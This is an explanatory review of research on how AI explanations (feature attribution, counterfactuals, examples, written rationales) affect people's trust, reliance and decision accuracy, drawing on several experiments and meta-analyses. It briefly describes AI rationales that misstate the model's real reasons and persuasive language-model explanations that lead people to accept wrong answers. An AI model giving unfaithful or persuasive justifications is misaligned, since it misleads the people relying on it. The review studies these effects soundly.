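# How AI explanations affect people's trust and the accuracy of their decisions

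## What is an AI explanation, and how is its effect on people measured?

An AI explanation is information that accompanies an AI system's answer and shows or justifies how the system reached it. Banks, hospitals and employers use AI systems to score applicants, read scans and rank candidates, and in many of these settings a person sees the system's answer and makes the final decision. The models behind such systems are often too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, so that person has little to check the answer against. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to provide explanations, on the working assumption that people can better judge when to accept an answer if they see the grounds for it. Whether this is true depends on how people behave, which researchers have measured in several ways that do not always give consistent results.

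### The main kinds of explanation

Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application for €20,000, and a model trained on past loans recommends rejecting it. The officer may follow that advice or overrule it, and the bank can add several kinds of explanation to help her decide.

Feature attribution is the most common type of explanation. It gives each input a number for how much it counted towards the AI's answer. For a loan applicant, two missed payments might count heavily towards rejection, existing debt somewhat less, and a long spell in the same job slightly towards approval. The numbers can appear as a bar chart, as coloured cells in the application form or as a few sentences of text. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) built all three versions from the same kind of attribution, for a task in which people predicted whether university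 students would drop out. With images, feature attribution produces a heatmap, a coloured layer that marks the regions with the most influence. A doctor looking at a chest X-ray might see a red patch over one lung beside the answer "pneumonia".

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had debts of €9,000 instead of €14,000. The applicant learns what to do next, but the explanation leaves out most of what went into the decision. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, such as four earlier applicants with nearly the same income and debts, three of whom defaulted. The officer has to work out what the cases have in common.

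A written rationale is a paragraph of prose, which large language models (the systems behind chatbots) now produce for almost any answer. Lastly, the screen may show a stated confidence, such as "78% sure". A confidence figure gives no reasons, but experimenters often test it beside the other kinds of explanation because it is also meant to help people decide whether to accept the answer.

Any of these explanations can be wrong about the model even when the model is right about the applicant. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed, and researchers have technical tests for it. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. If the model rejected the applicant mainly because of her postcode, but the written rationale talks about missed payments, the officer would probably find the rationale convincing even though it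 is false. A full printout of the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Prose explanations deserve particular suspicion. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites earlier work showing that a language model's step-by-step reasoning may not reflect the actual reasons for its answer.

### Why developers build explanations and the law asks for them

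Atf and Lewis attribute much of the surge in research to a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted explainable models that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Because the goal was appropriate trust, an explanation that made people trust a bad system more would have failed.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 writes similar hopes into law. It sets duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). One of these duties is human oversight, by someone like the loan officer in the example. Separately, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. According to a guide for companies, agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act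 Article 86*, the organisation that uses the system (here the bank) must provide the explanation, even when a human was involved between the AI's output and the decision.

An amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, those duties start on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and on 2 August 2028 for another. *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, puts credit scoring in the earlier group and medical devices in the later one, and lists human oversight among the delayed duties. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that obligations the amendments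 left unchanged keep their original dates. The right has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical force before December 2027 is less clear, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were also postponed.

### Trust and reliance

The loan officer's trust in the model is separate from whether she follows it, and experiments measure the two with different instruments.

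Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to rate four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. Reliance is what a person does with the advice, so experimenters can count it. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser but still take the advice because it is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, say that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

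How much people say they trust an AI is only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores correlated at r = .425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, which means the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In Johnson's *Raising the Stakes* (2026), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures, with AI advice. Johnson described the disease as life-threatening to one group and as mild to the other, and offered the first group a larger bonus for accuracy. The high-stakes group followed wrong advice more often, even though median trust was 3.38 in both groups.

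A questionnaire therefore cannot stand in for a record of decisions. For a single recommendation, that record has four possible entries:

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is the act of following wrong advice from an AI, while over-trust is the attitude of trusting an AI more than its accuracy warrants. A person can show either one without the other.

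### From reliance to accuracy

When a task has only two possible answers, the table settles how accurate the final decisions are. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its correct advice that the person follows, and o the share of its wrong advice that the person follows. The officer can end up right by following correct advice, which happens in p·a of all cases. She can also end up right by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in (1 − p)·(1 − o) of cases, because with two options the rejection of the wrong one leaves the right one. So:

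team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − o)

Schoeffer and colleagues write the same identity with different symbols. Suppose the bank's model is right on 70 of every 100 applications, and the bank tests two explanations.

| | Correct advice followed (a) | Wrong advice followed (o) | All advice followed | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 71% | 71% |
| Explanation A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 87% | 69% |
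| Explanation B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 75% | 81% |

Without an explanation, the officer follows 56 of the 70 correct recommendations and rejects 15 of the 30 wrong ones, so 71 of her 100 decisions are correct. With explanation A, she follows 63 of the correct recommendations but rejects only 6 of the wrong ones. She relies on the model much more, but her accuracy falls to 69%, slightly below the 70% the model would achieve alone. With explanation B, she also follows 63 of the correct recommendations but rejects 18 of the wrong ones, which raises her accuracy to 81%. If she would score below 81% without the model, she and the model have achieved complementary performance, meaning they are more accurate together than either is alone.

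By the formula, an explanation raises accuracy only if p times the increase in a exceeds (1 − p) times the increase in o. At p = 0.7, the increase in over-reliance can be up to 7/3 times the increase in correct reliance before accuracy falls. Explanation A exceeded that limit because it raised o by 0.3 and a by only 0.1. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same change in the officer's behaviour would have raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. Two experiments can therefore find the same effect on people but opposite effects on accuracy because one used a better model. This matters when a study reports accuracy but not a and o.

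Counting how often people follow advice, without checking whether that advice is correct, is even less informative. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 7 of 10 decisions and a person who follows it on 7 of 10. If the person follows exactly the seven correct recommendations, final accuracy is 100%. If they reject three correct ones and accept all three wrong ones, it is 40%. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows 70% of each, should expect 58%. On average, such a person can never beat the model, however often they follow it.

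*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an overall score can make explanations look more helpful than they are. Adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and by 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also couldn't detect a difference in how explanations affected agreement with right and wrong advice. They warn against taking the overall gain as a sign that people had learned to tell right advice from wrong.

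With three or more options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and then pick another wrong one, so the formula's second term needs the rate of error recovery, which is how often people reach the right answer when the AI's was wrong. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, but a bank may well prefer refusing ten good customers to suffering one large default, or the reverse.

### Two ratios and the need for a first answer

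The shares a and o have a weakness of their own. Suppose the officer approves a loan and the model's answer was also "approve". She may have reached that view unaided, in which case the advice changed nothing, but the count records her as having followed it. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking people to answer twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They then keep only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed, and compute two ratios:

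- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal. Neither can be calculated without the person's first answer, because that answer determines which cases are counted in the denominator.

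Go back to the officer without an explanation, who followed 56 of 70 correct recommendations and 15 of 30 wrong ones. Say that her first answers had already matched the model's on 50 of the 70 and on 10 of the 30. That leaves 20 applications on which the model was right and she was wrong, and she switched on 6 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 0.30. On the other 20 disagreements she was right and the model wrong. She held firm on 15, so her relative self-reliance is 0.75. By the first measure she follows four-fifths of good advice. By the second, good advice seldom changes her mind. (The sum assumes that she never abandons an answer the model agrees with. Spillner and colleagues saw people do that in only 0.68% of cases.)

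Researchers also use simpler measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines an agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. The officer's agreement fraction is 71% and her switch fraction is about 28%. The switch fraction is hard to judge as good or bad because 5 of her 11 switches were from a right answer to a wrong one.

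Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 199 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's answer (a prediction-only condition). The other also saw highlights of the words that counted most toward that answer, as identified by LIME, a feature-attribution method. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half, to have enough errors to study.

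Relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9% with the highlights (p = 0.05, at the usual threshold for significance), while relative self-reliance changed little, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Trust was also about the same, at 4.45 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, so someone using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the highlights had no effect. The effect was still modest. Between their first and final answers, people who saw the highlights gained 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the others lost 1.6. But the difference in final accuracy, 56.3% against 53.9%, was not statistically significant, and people who saw the highlights were not significantly more accurate in their final answers than they had been on their own.

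The ratios can also move in opposite directions, which an average would hide, so both are reported. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave higher relative AI reliance than feature attribution alone, by between 0.3% and 32.9%. The same explanations gave lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. The ranges are very wide, but the pattern resembles explanation A, in that people accepted more of the AI's correct advice and also more of its errors.

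Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's advice changes the situation under study. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decision-makers see the advice at once, and that people may cling to a first guess once they have made it. Spillner and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people who answered first agreed with the AI less often, or performed better together with it. Johnson partly avoided this problem by having people diagnose all the cases without AI first, then showing them the same cases with AI advice in a different order. Still, of the 22 experiments measuring appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 asked for an answer before the advice. Much of the best-measured evidence is therefore about people who had committed themselves before the AI's answer appeared, and a loan officer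 who opens a file with the AI's "reject" already at the top may behave differently.

### Proxy tasks and self-reports

Many evaluations do not measure people's decisions. Some ask people how much they like or trust an explanation. Others use a proxy task, typically one in which people read the explanation and predict the AI's answer. This assumes that people who can predict the model understand it, and will therefore use it well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of evaluation in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*.

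One study used photographs of 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI's explanation either showed four similar plates for which the AI had the fat content or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In a proxy task, 183 people recruited online were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% said they would prefer to work with that version. Their predictions were 64% accurate with both kinds of explanation.

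In the second experiment, 102 other people did the actual task of judging the plates themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, which showed similar plates half of the time and listed ingredients the other half. People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred that version. People in the proxy task had preferred the similar plates, so their preference did not predict the preference in the actual task.

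People trusted and preferred the explanations that used ingredients, but these made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. In those cases, they reached the right answer 48% of the time with ingredients and 63% of the time with similar plates. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with ingredients (81% correct) and with similar plates (78%).

This did not show up in overall accuracy. If the AI was right on three plates in four, as in the proxy task, the formula gives about 74% for similar plates and 73% for ingredients, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two. People who saw explanations were more accurate (74%) than people who saw only recommendations (68%), which counts in favour of explanations, although the AI alone would also have scored roughly 74%.

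Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from effort, because a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it. Consistent with this, when 11 people in a small follow-up did the real task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay closer attention, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Spillner and colleagues later found direct signs of skipping in their student drop-out task. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation in 44.8% of cases, and 87% missed an instruction that the researchers had hidden in one explanation. That explanation belonged to the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read it. An experiment that shows people an explanation therefore measures the effect of displaying it, whether or not they read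 it.

The food study had tiny comparison groups and a simulated AI, and little was at stake in the answers. These are clear weaknesses, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results. One solid counterexample is enough to show that proxy tasks and self-reports can mislead, though not how often they do.

### How few methods researchers test with people

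Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the Scopus database for terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Only 253 had such terms. The researchers read those and found that 16 were off topic and 128 had tested an explanation method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. The other 109 gave various reasons for not doing so, such as that their method was explainable by design.

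The figure is almost certainly too low, because Suh and colleagues did not check the roughly 18,000 papers without those terms, and a paper can report a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. They note that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which included an evaluation with users. The share therefore depends heavily on which papers one counts. On either figure, researchers propose most explanation methods without evidence that the methods help anyone.

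The existing tests vary widely in quality. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many measured little more than whether participants said they found the method explainable, the kind of self-report that was misleading in the food study. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed are much stronger, because their review included only experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. But 20 of the 22 used novices or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI.

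## Do explanations make people's decisions more accurate on average?

Few papers on explainable AI include a test with people, but researchers now have enough experiments to pool the results. On average, people who see an AI's answer with an explanation are clearly more accurate than people who work alone, but barely more accurate than people who see only the answer. An experiment needs all three groups to make both comparisons.

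### An experiment with three groups

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) recruited 300 people online. Half of them read census records and judged whether each person had a high income. The other half read about criminal defendants and judged whether each had reoffended within two years. Each task had three groups of 50 people: one worked without AI, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an explanation. Everyone made 50 decisions after 10 practice ones, and learned after each one whether they had been right. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

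The explanation was a rule produced by anchor LIME, a method related to the LIME method used in the hotel-review experiment. Each rule lists a few facts about a person that were enough to determine the AI's answer, whatever the person's other details. For example, a rule might be "high income, because married and has a degree".

The table shows each group's average accuracy, as listed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022). The last column is the AI's own accuracy on the cases people saw.

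| Task | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 83.9% |
| Reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% | 69.2% |

On the income task, people were nine points more accurate with explained predictions than without AI, and six points more accurate with predictions alone. The three-point difference between explained and unexplained predictions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they could reasonably have concluded that the explanations improved people's decisions. On the reoffending task, the AI did not significantly improve accuracy, with or without explanations.

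The rules shown as explanations didn't visibly change people's behaviour either. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when it erred, but the rules did not improve that sense. The rules also had no significant effect on people's confidence. A person's accuracy depended most on how accurate the AI was on the 50 cases drawn for that person. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw the AI's predictions did better than the AI.

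### Putting different experiments on one scale

Three percentage points mean more in a task where everyone scores about the same than in one where scores vary widely. Researchers who pool experiments therefore convert each result to a standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average with explanation − average without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the group's average. On the income task it was about 10.6 points, so the explanations' effect was (73 − 70) / 10.6 = 0.28 standard deviations. On the reoffending task it was about 7.0 points, so the effect was (60 − 63.9) / 7.0 = −0.55. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

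The same kind of explanation in the same paper therefore produced a small gain and a medium loss. The loss deserves some caution because two analyses of it are hard to reconcile. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of −0.95 to −0.15, which excludes zero, but the difference was far from significant in Alufaisan and colleagues' own test (p > 0.75).

A meta-analysis averages many such figures and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The three meta-analyses of accuracy and performance below assume that the true effect varies between experiments and estimate its average. They also report I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not explain.

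### The pooled gain in accuracy

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, people chose between answers that the researchers could score as right or wrong, and different people saw different versions of the AI. Haag excluded 82 other articles because they had no suitable control group.

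AI with explanations improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), and by 0.09 compared with the AI's prediction alone (0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these gains are about five points and one point. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

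Even the one-point gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were unclear random assignment, removing participants after the experiment had begun, and having no plan for the analysis. The table breaks down the comparison with prediction-only groups by this rating and by type of explanation.

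| Experiments included | Gain over prediction only | p |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | < 0.01 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | < 0.01 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | 0.83 |

Experiments with a higher risk of bias found larger gains, and the differences between the three risk levels are statistically significant (p = 0.02). Only four of the 33 experiments had a high risk of bias, so the 0.28 figure rests on little evidence. But when Haag left out those four, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (−0.01 to 0.15). The ratings were also somewhat lenient, because an experiment whose only flaw was a missing analysis plan still counted as low-risk.

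Feature attribution is the only type with a significant gain of its own, but this doesn't show that it works better than the others, since the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The intervals for examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21) both include the result for feature attribution. The grouping is also rough, since Haag counts anchor rules, like those in the income experiment, as counterfactuals. Haag suspects that the fit between an explanation's form and the task matters more than its type, an idea taken from cognitive fit theory. The three types don't include written rationales from language models, so these averages provide little evidence about the explanations that chatbots give.

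The size of the effect varied between experiments. I² was 86% for the comparison with no support and 50% for the comparison with prediction only. Five unusual comparisons out of 68 caused most of the variation in the second case. When Haag removed them, I² fell to 15% and the average stayed about the same, at 0.10. Explanations seem to make very little difference in most experiments and a large difference, for better or worse, in a few. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy or the validity of the explanations accounts for the large differences, because most experiments did not report the necessary measures or differed too little in them.

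An earlier meta-analysis, published by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, found nearly the same average gain, 0.07, but with a much wider interval of −0.15 to 0.30. It covered only nine articles, which yielded 11 comparisons between explained and unexplained AI with 999 people in total. The two estimates are not independent, because the analyses share some experiments and Haag reused some of the earlier statistics. Schemmer and colleagues also counted a confidence figure as an explanation, whereas Haag's analysis included some groups that saw one among the groups that it treated as receiving only a prediction.

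Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which showed that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. A hospital or bank that adds explanations to its system could therefore see a substantial gain or loss, and it can't tell which from the average. The largest gain among the experiments they pooled (1.36) came from people who chose insulin doses with the help of similar past cases, but only 15 people saw those explanations.

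They also found that people with explained AI did much better than people with no AI on text such as reviews (0.72), but no better on tables of data (0.01), which are closer to the loan officer's form full of figures. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice, and the text and table tasks also differed in other ways.

### People and AI together

These figures don't show whether the bank would do better to let the model decide alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments supplied 370 effect sizes.

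On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The loss was concentrated in decision tasks (−0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (0.19), but the gain was not statistically significant.

Combining people with AI beat both when people were the better of the two (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same set-up for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and the AI was 73% accurate, but together they reached only 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone, the AI was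 again 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations would be most useful where people are weak, because they need help deciding whether to accept the AI's answer.

In these experiments, explanations didn't help people and AI perform better together. People working with AI fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.25 with explanations and by 0.21 without them, a difference that was not significant. Their gain over people working alone was also about the same, at 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

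The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. The comparison is largely between different experiments, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and their results varied far more than chance would explain (I² = 97.7%). Explanations could have helped in some experiments even if they made no difference on average. Haag's analysis is a better test because it compares people who did the same task with the same AI, but it also found an average effect close to zero.

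### The effect on trust

There is more evidence on trust, but it is harder to interpret. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies, and their main estimate of the average correlation between explainability and trust is 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218). This means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" later on. "Weak" fits better, since a moderate correlation starts at 0.3 on the scale they use.

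If every study had given explanations to a random half of its participants, a correlation of 0.20 between explanations and trust would correspond to a standardised mean difference of about 0.40. That is more than four times Haag's figure of 0.09 for accuracy, and it would suggest that explanations raise trust much more than they raise accuracy.

But not all of the 90 studies were experiments of that kind. Seventeen focused on data governance and ethics, 22 on transparency and bias, and 18 on interface design, while the rest covered a mixture of topics. Sixty measured trust mainly with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis also looked for studies that reported statistics such as composite reliability, which describes how consistent the items in a questionnaire are with each other. This suggests that many of the correlations came from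 surveys in which the same people rated both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it. Someone who likes a system will probably rate it highly on both, even if no explanation changed their opinion of it.

A correlation pooled from such different studies can show that explainability and trust tend to go together, usually weakly, but not how much trust an explanation adds. The strength of the link also varies considerably between studies (I² = 78%). The correlation doesn't take into account how accurate the system is, so it can't show whether the trust was deserved.

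An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured both accuracy and confidence. People answered questions before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially, to 49.8%, when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Yet the explanation made them significantly more confident (p = 0.010). The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so if that figure held for these questions, people would have done far better by accepting every answer. Alufaisan and colleagues found no such rise in confidence, so explanations don't always have this effect.

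### What an average of zero can hide

In the income and reoffending experiment, explanations changed neither accuracy nor how often people followed the AI. An average can also stay flat because two large changes cancel out. By the formula for team accuracy, if an AI is right 75% of the time and an explanation leads people to follow 4 points more of its correct advice and 12 points more of its wrong advice, accuracy stays the same. Haag pooled overall accuracy, as did Schemmer and colleagues, so we can't tell from their averages whether explanations had offsetting effects like these or were ignored.

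Schemmer and colleagues describe two of the experiments they pooled in which explanations changed people's decisions without clearly changing their average accuracy. In one, by Carton and colleagues, people judged whether online comments were toxic, and the AI highlighted words or passages that pointed towards toxicity. Accuracy was between 51.8% and 52.6% with three versions of the highlights and 52.5% without them. But people who saw highlights tended to flag fewer harmless comments and let more toxic ones through, perhaps because they paid less attention to the text that was not highlighted. That shift would matter a great deal to a moderator, but it can't be seen in the average. In the other, the insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, there was no significant difference in accuracy, but people followed the AI's advice more often when it came with an explanation, whether or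 not the advice was correct.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) shows the same pattern with explanations written by language models. People followed the AI more often when it explained itself, but their average accuracy hardly changed. When the researchers separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong answers. People who saw only the prediction were best at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

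## Why do people accept wrong answers more often when they are explained?

An AI can give reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Its explanations may help people tell good advice from bad, or they may make people more likely to accept whatever it recommends. Experiments that separate these two effects have mostly found the second, which doesn't protect people from the AI's mistakes.

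### Readier acceptance and better judgement

The formula for team accuracy shows why the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an explanation raises a and o, the shares of right and wrong advice that people follow, by the same amount, d. If the AI's accuracy is p, team accuracy then changes by:

p·d − (1 − p)·d = d(2p − 1)

If explanations make people accept an AI's answers 10 percentage points more often, whether the answers are right or wrong, the accuracy of their decisions rises by 8 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time and by 4 points with one that is right 70% of the time. At 50% it doesn't change, and at 40% it falls by 2 points. People respond to the explanations in the same way in all four cases and get no better at spotting errors.

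If the explanation also improves people's judgement, a rises by d + e and o by only d − e, so the change in accuracy becomes d(2p − 1) + e. Because e does not depend on p, better judgement adds the same amount to accuracy whether the AI is good or poor. In the loan example, explanation A raised a by 10 points and o by 30, so d was 20 points and e was −10. Explanation B raised a by 10 points and lowered o by 10, so d was zero and the whole gain came from e, which was 10 points.

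The average accuracy gain of about one percentage point that Haag found could come entirely from people accepting the AI's advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept both its right and its wrong advice 3 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 1.2 points. The same change would not affect accuracy in an experiment where the AI is right in exactly half of the cases, such as the one with hotel reviews.

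Explanations rarely raise people's acceptance of correct and wrong advice equally, partly because people already follow most correct advice. If someone accepts 95% of correct advice, that rate can rise by only 5 percentage points, while their acceptance of wrong advice may have room to rise much more. Persuasive explanations can therefore increase acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of correct advice, even if people's judgement is no worse.

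### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's accuracy, the AI was usually much better at the task than the people were. People could improve just by agreeing with it more often. The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that blind agreement would do little to improve accuracy.

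The study used three tasks. In two of them, people judged whether each of 50 reviews of beers or books was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 84% of the reviews. In the third, people answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI answered 65% of these questions correctly, and people in a pilot study answered 67% correctly.

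Each condition had about 100 people. One group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence. The remaining groups also saw one of these explanations:

- One-sided: the words in a review that most supported the AI's answer, or a short argument for its answer to a logic question.
- Two-sided: the same, plus the words or argument for the next most likely answer.
- Adaptive: one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it was not.

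The LIME method selected the words for the reviews, except in an extra group for which a researcher picked the phrases by hand. Researchers also prepared all the arguments for the logic questions. After each answer, people learned whether they were right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not achieve by always following the AI.

On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate when they also saw a one-sided explanation. The difference between the last two was not significant, and no explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task beyond showing the AI's answer and confidence. Every group with AI was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, including the group that saw no explanations.

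Average accuracy stayed flat because it combined changes in opposite directions. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw one-sided explanations were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong than people who saw only the AI's confidence. A review has only two possible answers, so lower accuracy when the AI was wrong means that people accepted more of its wrong answers.

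On the book reviews, by contrast, one-sided explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's errors on books easy to spot, and so learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people on the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the logic questions.

In the pilot study, two-sided explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice, presumably because they also saw the case against the AI's answer. The adaptive version made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews where it was unsure, so people who doubted it on all of them would also have rejected correct answers.

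Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Among the sampled comments from people who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. In another 9%, people said the highlights helped them skim.

### Medical students and the break-even accuracy

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, an unfinished draft, Khanna, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with 257 medical students in China. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, and then revised their estimates. The recommendations were right about 73% of the time. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw clinical reasons for it, such as the patient's symptoms and test results. The draft measures accuracy as the probability a student assigned to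 the correct diagnosis.

According to the abstract, explanations raised this probability by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. The gain and the loss cancel when:

4.3p = 4.6(1 − p), so p = 4.6 / 8.9 ≈ 52%

By these figures, explanations would help on average if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time and do harm if it is right less often. This assumes that the gain and the loss don't depend on the AI's accuracy, but they might. People who notice frequent errors may discount the explanations, as the readers of book reviews perhaps did, and a better AI's few errors may be harder to spot.

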